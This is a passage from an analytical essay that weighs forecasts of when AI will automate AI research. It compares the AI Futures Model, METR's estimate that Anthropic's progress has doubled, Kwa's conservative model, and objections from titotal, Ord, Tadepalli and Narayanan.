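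Greenblatt did not treat this as decisive. Much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still speed it up a great deal. But he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). If METR is right about Anthropic, one of his reasons for caution was mistaken, though his observations about judgement still hold.

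### The AI Futures Model

Clark and Greenblatt weigh the evidence informally. The AI Futures Project turns similar reasoning into a model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The first stage estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version does this by extending METR's trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would have.

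In a simplified case, suppose the horizon is one working week in November 2026, doubles every 3.6 months, and has to reach one working year of 50 weeks. That takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, which gives July 2028. Requiring three working years instead would move the date only to about January 2029. The real calculation needs more doublings because it starts from the shorter 80% horizon.

The model then adjusts this trend. Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI that speeds up research would bring it forward, as would faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon. The group expects such growth because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If each doubling in the example took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach a year after about 16 months and become infinite after 36 months, because the doubling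 times (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on) add up to 36 months.

That assumption strongly affects the forecast, and the data do little to settle it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which presents Kwa's February 2026 model, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. Changing the one that controls how much easier successive doublings get could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project itself says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are guesses.

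The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. By now the company can write code for its experiments very quickly but has limited computing power to run them, so it needs research taste to get more from each one. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how fast its taste improves. A third stage covers what happens after AI has taken over the research. The group runs the model many times with different values for each parameter, and the spread of resulting dates is the forecast.

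### Extrapolating coding uplift minus one

By August 2026 the group had become dissatisfied with relying on the time horizon. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland and colleagues therefore made coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers, their preferred basis for the forecast. Engineers with no useful AI have an uplift of 1, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one, and the simple version of the method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. It has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

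- an uplift of 2 today;
- a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus one;
- an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder.

AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months at 5 months per doubling. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The forecast depends more on the present uplift than on the uplift required. The full AI Futures Model requires an uplift of 32 in its median case, and using that figure would delay the date by less than four months, to about September 2028. Anthropic's staff estimated their present uplift at 4 in April, and starting from 4 in August would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo thought the lowest plausible value was roughly 1.04, the low end of METR's results from a study of programmers. Starting from 1.04, the Automated Coder would not arrive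 until about spring 2030.

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean the contribution grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth came from one unusually strong model, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought the growth was slower.

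If staff overestimate their uplift by a constant factor, the surveys would distort its level more than its trend. The group similarly argues that, unless the bias has been growing, the surveys still show more than three doublings in under a year. This is a fair defence, but enthusiasm, and with it the bias, could grow along with the use of the tools, and the surveys cannot rule that out.

### Anthropic's chart of automation levels

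A newer trend is the growing share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude does. Anthropic published measurements of this in September 2026, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, where AI works with no people involved. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above. None of the work was fully autonomous.

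Anthropic based the chart on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July, which it sorted into 542 categories, some of them subdivisions of others. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. AI judges can cover far more tasks than people could, but a systematic error in how Claude judges who is leading a piece of work would affect the whole chart.

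Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the chart and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. By rough arithmetic, if the share of AI-led work follows an S-curve that passes through 1% in February and 26% in August, it reaches 99% around the middle of 2027, which is why the projected dates are so early.

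But people still contribute to work that AI leads. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs no human help, and the share of work at that level was zero throughout. Any date for full automation drawn from this chart therefore depends on a guess about how soon AI-led work becomes autonomous. The last few human contributions might disappear quickly, or they might be difficult to automate.

### The November 2026 methods

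After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues devised several quick methods for estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In the simplest, they assume that research taste improves in step with AI's general capability. They extend the recent, faster pace in a straight line until AI matches the best human researcher, without allowing for any further speed-up from automation.

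Another method extrapolates the uplift that staff report for themselves. A third uses the amount by which uplift rises with each point on Epoch's capabilities index. That amount must have been growing lately, and the method assumes it will keep growing at the same rate. If the staff's reports are accurate, this third method gives December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since, the growth has been steeper and the date is July 2027. The group also extrapolated Anthropic's chart and used a toy model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

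In the most elaborate method, the group runs the AI Futures Model with many combinations of parameters, keeps only the runs in which AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, and looks at when those runs reach the milestone.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
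| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration, and because the runs that survive the filter usually start with AI that is better at research. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If AI's research taste was in fact well below that, the model matched the speed-up for the wrong reason. When the group tightened the filter to also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

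The filtered forecast also relies on a small and unusual set of the model's runs, because the model had made a speed-up this large look very unlikely. Those are the right runs to use if the model's structure is correct and only some of its values were wrong. If the structure is wrong, they may have little to do with what is happening at Anthropic.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than the length of the table suggests. Several depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up, and the surveys and the automation chart also come from Anthropic. An error about that one company would shift most of the dates in the same direction.

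### METR's conservative model

Kwa built his February model to find out how much of the AI Futures Project's conclusion would survive in a simpler form with cautious assumptions. It has 8 parameters, took about 15 hours to make, and gives over 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 as its median. The central quantity is *f*, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, and those hold everything else up, so

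labour uplift = 1 / (1 − *f*)

The uplift is 2 when half the tasks are automated, 20 when 95% are, and 100 when 99% are. The automated fraction rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows.

This method is closely related to the August one, though it looks very different. The formula implies that uplift minus one equals *f*/(1 − *f*), and on Kwa's S-curve that ratio grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. He starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With the middle of his range for how readily extra capability turns into automation, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months, compared with Kokotajlo's five. They roughly agree about the present, since the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, carried forward to August, gives an uplift of about 2.

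The following dates use only this arithmetic, starting from an uplift of 2 in August 2026.

| Uplift to reach | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Kokotajlo's value for the Automated Coder) | May 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 100 (99% automation) | May 2029 | Second half of 2031 |

So about a year of the gap between May 2028 and late 2032 comes from Kwa's more demanding milestone, and more than two years from his slower doubling. His simulations give even later dates, partly because good ideas get harder to find and growth in compute slows after 2029. At the fast end of his range, uplift minus one would double about every five months, as in Kokotajlo's forecast. Kwa and Kokotajlo therefore differ largely on an empirical question, which is how much more capable a model has to become before it can take over a given share of the remaining work.

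Other differences were deliberate. METR lists three conservative assumptions: AI's abilities never improve faster than exponentially on their own, AI approaches 100% of the work without reaching it, and doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others. The AI Futures Model relaxes all three. Unlike Kwa's model, it also treats research taste as a separate skill that multiplies the value of each experiment. But Kwa lets extra compute substitute more easily for labour, which makes progress faster in his model.

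Kwa thinks any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. In his own model, a later date required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. His result is therefore good evidence that automated AI research within about ten years does not depend on the bolder assumptions. But it is evidence against automation in the next two or three years, because such early dates need at least some of the assumptions he left out. However, he chose his parameter values in February, before most of the acceleration that METR reported.

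### What the argument needs to be true

All the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on the trends continuing for another year or two. The trends could slow if companies run short of chips, useful training data or cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. A moderate slowdown would not ruin the case, but it could delay the milestone past the end of the window. For example, if the doubling time in the August method were seven months instead of five, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2029 instead of May 2028.

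Research judgement also has to improve along with everything else, or matter less than Greenblatt thinks. If it lags, companies could have an Automated Coder in 2028 and still need people to choose the experiments. Newsroom America reports that staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in METR's November tests. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste depends on this gap closing within about a year.

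Finally, the present speed-up has to be real and caused by AI. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The 2027 dates depend heavily on this. Without that speed-up, the best guide is what the same forecasters believed in August, when only Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. The older trends alone therefore make full automation by the end of 2028 a serious possibility, but the claim that it will probably happen in 2027 rests mainly on the evidence from Anthropic.

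## The objection that such confidence is hard to justify

Some critics of the near dates accept the measured trends but deny that any trend, survey or assessment available today can justify saying that AI will probably take over AI research by a particular year. Toby Ord argues more generally in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people aren't sure when AI will transform the world, and shouldn't be, because there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date.

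### Results that depend on a few judgements

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the code behind *AI 2027*'s forecast of superhuman coders, an earlier and slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The model assigned about 40% probability to the time horizon growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), however capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026. The 10% was a guess, and every run of the simulation used the same value.

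The team gave another 40% or so to a curve it called exponential, but this curve also grew faster than exponentially because the model separately sped up research as AI improved. When titotal ran this speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution at 3–30%. For its preferred method, the team fitted a curve to scores on a research-engineering benchmark in the write-up, but the code used each forecaster's own guess instead.

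The critique also argued that the data available at the time were consistent with very different futures. It plotted six curves, each with some argument for it, and read off when they reached the 80% horizons that the two main forecasters required for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic required 1.5 months and Eli Lifland 10 years.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
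| *AI 2027*'s curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Fast pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later data has ruled out some of these curves. The two fastest put the horizon at 1.5 months by mid-2026, but according to Todd, the 80% horizon had only reached three hours in April. METR's long trend was too slow, since it would have given about one hour by then. The fast pace of 2024–25 has roughly held, but even on that curve, the date for a superhuman coder shifts by two years depending on how long a horizon it needs, which is still a guess.

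Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He conceded several mistakes, withdrew one argument for the faster curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He also agreed that a graph the team had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model. He defended using intuition where data were missing, and said that even without any built-in acceleration, the model still gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the critique would not move the team's median much, but later wrote that it might.

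The replacement model of December 2025 predicted superhuman coders about five years later than the old model did on comparable settings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is automated. Part of that change came from fixing a bug. New parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for experiment compute each added about a year.

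The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, assuming that the time horizon grows exponentially moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. The August 2026 version depended less on that assumption, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already thought.

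The best reply is that rejecting these models does not justify predicting a late date. Five of titotal's six curves reach even the ten-year horizon by 2035, though they all assume that growth continues, and Thomas Kwa's deliberately cautious model gave 2032. The models' reliance on guesses is a good reason to distrust the difference between 2027 and 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that automation could come within a decade.

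### Forecasts that move by years within months

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later by years during 2025, then earlier again during 2026. In February 2026, the group guessed in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether AI would take off in 2027. By November, its forecasters all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive that year.

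Revising the forecast was better than ignoring METR's assessment of Anthropic. But even under the group's most aggressive model, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues then accepted had less than a 4% chance. A surprise that large should reduce trust in the model as well as change the forecast date. Suppose someone had thought in August that the model was 80% likely to be sound, and that so large a speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 20% chance if it was not. Accepting the speed-up should then lower her confidence in the model from 80% to 44% (0.032 / 0.072).

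She might instead conclude that METR's central estimate is too high. METR thought the overall multiple could be as low as 1.3, and someone who trusted the model in August has reason to favour the lower part of METR's range. The filtered forecast of February 2027 assumes the higher figure.

The model predicted too little acceleration, so defenders of the new dates can rightly say that its failure is no reason to return to its later dates. But this supports "sooner than we thought in August" much better than it supports any particular year.

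### Fast news and slow news

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people revise their forecasts readily on news of fast progress but little on news of slow progress. When METR's report came out, some readers posted that it had made them feel physically ill. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but within weeks he became less comfortable with them.

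Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's recovery is evidence that AI's help with research is not yet decisive. He had not expected the company to catch up, because he assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then its Gemini 4 models closed most of the gap in public models, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help were already decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should have struggled to do this. Tadepalli concedes that Google DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. He also thinks that extra experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and he doubts that automated research would lead straight to superintelligence.

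Under probability theory, a forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after reading a report, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives full automation a 35% chance by the end of 2028, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the report will find a large acceleration. If that finding would raise her estimate to 65%, then any other result must lower it to 25% on average, because 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 25% = 35%. She can't justify raising her estimate to 65% after that finding if any other result would have left it at 35%.

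The same example shows why the charge is hard to prove. A rare finding moves her by 30 points and a common one by only 10, so an onlooker would see large shifts towards early dates and small shifts away from them even if she reasoned perfectly. In 2025, the AI Futures Project also changed its forecast to later dates, partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Tadepalli's criticism applies better to people who changed their forecasts to 2027 in November 2026 but hadn't reacted to the previous year's evidence of slower progress.

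### Private evidence and a small circle of forecasters

Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence that moved forecasts most in November. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in the published report. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information was pushing him towards somewhat earlier dates, but his readers could not evaluate that information.

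Anthropic also has money at stake. It told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe its AI is speeding up its research, though the same statement gives regulators a reason to intervene.

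Many of the people who interpret this evidence work closely together. Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her article, and Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with his article on Anthropic's prediction. In August, Kokotajlo took one of his main parameters partly from Lifland and Greenblatt. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety and in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist movements, which are concerned with careful reasoning and doing good effectively, have settled on the view that superintelligence is imminent.

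Williams still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, since AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the view seriously. Members of the circle also disagree at times. Greenblatt, for example, gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI only a 6% chance of coming true.

### Anthropic's date and Greenblatt's test

Predictions that AGI would arrive soon have failed before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025, but Greenblatt believed this had not happened.

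Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 will be tested next. Writing for Redwood Research in late 2025, Greenblatt proposed that the forecast will have clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously falls short on all three parts of his definition of powerful AI: automating AI research, remote scientific work and most remote white-collar jobs.

He also worked out what should happen before then, to learn something sooner. To do this, he compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

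| Date | What the schedule requires |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully or almost fully automated |
| February 2027 | AI research fully or almost fully automated |
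| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

As of early December 2026, the evidence is mixed. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold, which was ahead of the schedule, but task length is far behind it. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the horizon on real engineering work inside a company. Halving METR's November estimate of about a working week gives two or three days, which is between what the schedule required for March and for June. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said "we are not there yet" about AI that can develop its own successor, and that such AI was not inevitable.

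The forecast therefore looks likely to be wrong, but Greenblatt also expected too little progress. METR's trend at the time pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the November measurement was well over twice that.

A failure in July would be only weak evidence against dates a year or two later. Greenblatt read Anthropic as giving a probability of about 50%, and half of all well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail. He mainly wants the people who made the prediction to admit it and change their views if they were wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted AGI by 2027, can't be fully judged yet either. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions to be on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

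### How recent forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd responds to the old failures by pointing to a more recent record, in which most forecasters made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of progress with surveys, forecasts from a panel he had joined in August 2025, and his own earlier writing.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
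| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

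Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but still too cautious. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months happens in six to eighteen months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which is a large assumption, Anthropic's March 2025 prediction would come true between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2030.

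Most of these questions concern benchmarks or revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The record is good evidence that people underestimate how fast AI improves at tasks with clear scores, but it is not direct evidence of whether AI can take over research.

The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario in February 2026. For each numerical prediction about 2025, it calculated how fast events had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method, and the team's headline figure was about 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but the team trusted those figures less because seven of the predictions were about computing power.

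The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the inaccurate graph that titotal had criticised.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as the team expected. The August regrading put the pace at 70–90%, but by then the team had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slower than predicted. Both gradings cover only the less controversial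 part of the scenario, since AI does not take over research until 2027.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of this kind match benchmarks much better than real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If Anthropic's own tasks are similar, then Greenblatt's halving of METR's horizon was far too small a reduction, and powerful AI is further behind schedule than it looks.

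### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long. Forecasters have followed the evidence, and the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. But experts still disagree widely, and in his Forethought essay Ord argues that people should respond to such lasting disagreement by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. If the remaining 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates, he gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by spring 2029.

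In July Ord, whose median forecast for AGI is 2038, explained to Wiblin why it could easily be more than a decade away. Nobody knows whether advanced AI needs only many small improvements to present methods or also rare creative ideas. Today's models may be able to make the small improvements, but they have not yet shown they can produce the creative ideas. Even a superintelligent system could start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. Ord thinks gaining that experience might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job, because the system could not learn from events that had not happened yet.

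He applies the same uncertainty to early dates. He told Wiblin that he could not rule out Kokotajlo's suggestion of nine months, or even that transformative AI already existed in secret, though he thought both unlikely. He thinks it could well arrive during the current US presidential term, but probably won't. He also thinks that governments still give early arrival too little weight, and that people should not use the uncertainty to pick the date that suits them.

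Ord's argument is strongest if the disagreeing experts are about equally well informed. If some of them have much better evidence, for example from inside the companies, the others should move towards them instead of meeting them halfway. METR's assessment, which came after Ord gave these figures, should also shift some of his probability towards earlier dates. His case for a wide range of dates does not by itself support 10% over 30% for the next two years, because a wide range is compatible with either.

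### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the near-term dates for a more specific reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

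In September 2026, Narayanan applied the view to Anthropic's chart of automation levels. He argued that handing tasks to AI differs from automating them, and that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, speeding up progress or starting an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in AI research, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. AI could then lead nearly all the tasks without a sudden change in the pace of research.

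Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers produce more while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas. He sets aside AI's present weaknesses in creativity and judgement because developers might overcome them soon, so better models alone would not refute his argument.

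METR's November assessment is a more direct challenge to Narayanan because it concerns the pace of progress. If that pace has doubled at Anthropic, mostly because of AI, then automating tasks has sped up progress in at least one company even while people still did the work in between. Narayanan could answer that a capabilities index measures production rather than true progress, which he thinks becomes clear only in retrospect. His claim that people will remain a bottleneck is still unsettled. It would be wrong if a company could remove its human researchers without slowing down.

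### Lower odds or a wider spread

Becoming less certain can raise or lower the probability of an early date. Someone whose median is 2038, and who had been fairly sure of it, should raise her probability for 2028 when she becomes less sure. Someone who expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should move most of the probability she takes away from that year to later years, because the milestone can come at most a year earlier than she expects but could come decades later.

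Suppose one forecaster gives full automation a 70% chance by the end of 2028. She then decides there is a one-in-three chance that her whole approach is wrong, in which case she would say 10%. Her estimate falls to 50%. A sceptic who starts at 3%, and allows a one-in-three chance that the first forecaster's 70% is right, should move to about 25%.

Some of the criticisms would lower the probability further, because they claim that forecasts err toward early dates. People may overreact to news of fast progress, and the companies and forecasters with the best evidence may be inclined to believe in early dates. Todd's results suggest a bias the other way, at least for benchmarks and revenue, and nobody has measured either bias for forecasts of automated research. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that full automation will probably come in 2027, but not to treat the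 chance of it by the end of 2028 as negligible. Patel reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and that Erdil still gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029.

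## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In November, many forecasts moved to 2027 because METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Most people in the debate agree that AI helps, but they disagree about how much progress has sped up, and how much of the speedup comes from AI doing researchers' work rather than from extra computing power for experiments.

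### What METR did and found

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

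Some of the data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try these models and relied on records and interviews. The records included the date when most employees could first use each model, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Including the unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same steady pace before and after it. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published alongside one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9.

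Anthropic's internal capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the company's last twelve months of progress would have taken nearly two years. METR also used other evidence to reach its overall estimate of about 2, and not everyone on its team agreed with that estimate.

### How firm the doubling is

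The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which affects how large the step from one strong model to the next appears. Its alternative analyses gave multiples from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

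When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent speed-up is only a correction.

METR's baseline could also be too slow, because Anthropic went through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. That would overstate the later speedup. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline, for example, a multiple of 1.9 would become about 1.6.

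All these figures describe tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work.

Anthropic had reached similar figures. In its public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Mowshowitz adds that in late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates rest on much the same internal data, so they don't independently confirm METR's result, but they make it less likely that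 the result came from a quirk in METR's analysis.

The public report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra says the redactions removed a wide range of supporting evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for attributing it to AI. Mowshowitz says they also removed the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain.

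The published index results alone are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, so an outsider has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. METR had no financial stake in the answer and saw much more than it could publish, so its estimate of about 2 times is a fair reason to put more weight on the middle of that range than on 1.1 times.

### How much of the increase METR credits to AI

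METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index result to AI gives 0.72, or a speed-up of about 1.72-fold, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts.

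Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, but METR's account mostly covers AI that helps people do research.

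### Cotra's route from a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra estimates in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working about ten times faster.

Cotra separates the contributions of methods and hardware, which add up to the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of progress to methods and one-third to hardware. If the overall pace doubles from 1 to 2 while hardware still contributes one-third, methods have to contribute five-thirds instead of two-thirds, or 2.5 times as much. If methods initially supply only half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

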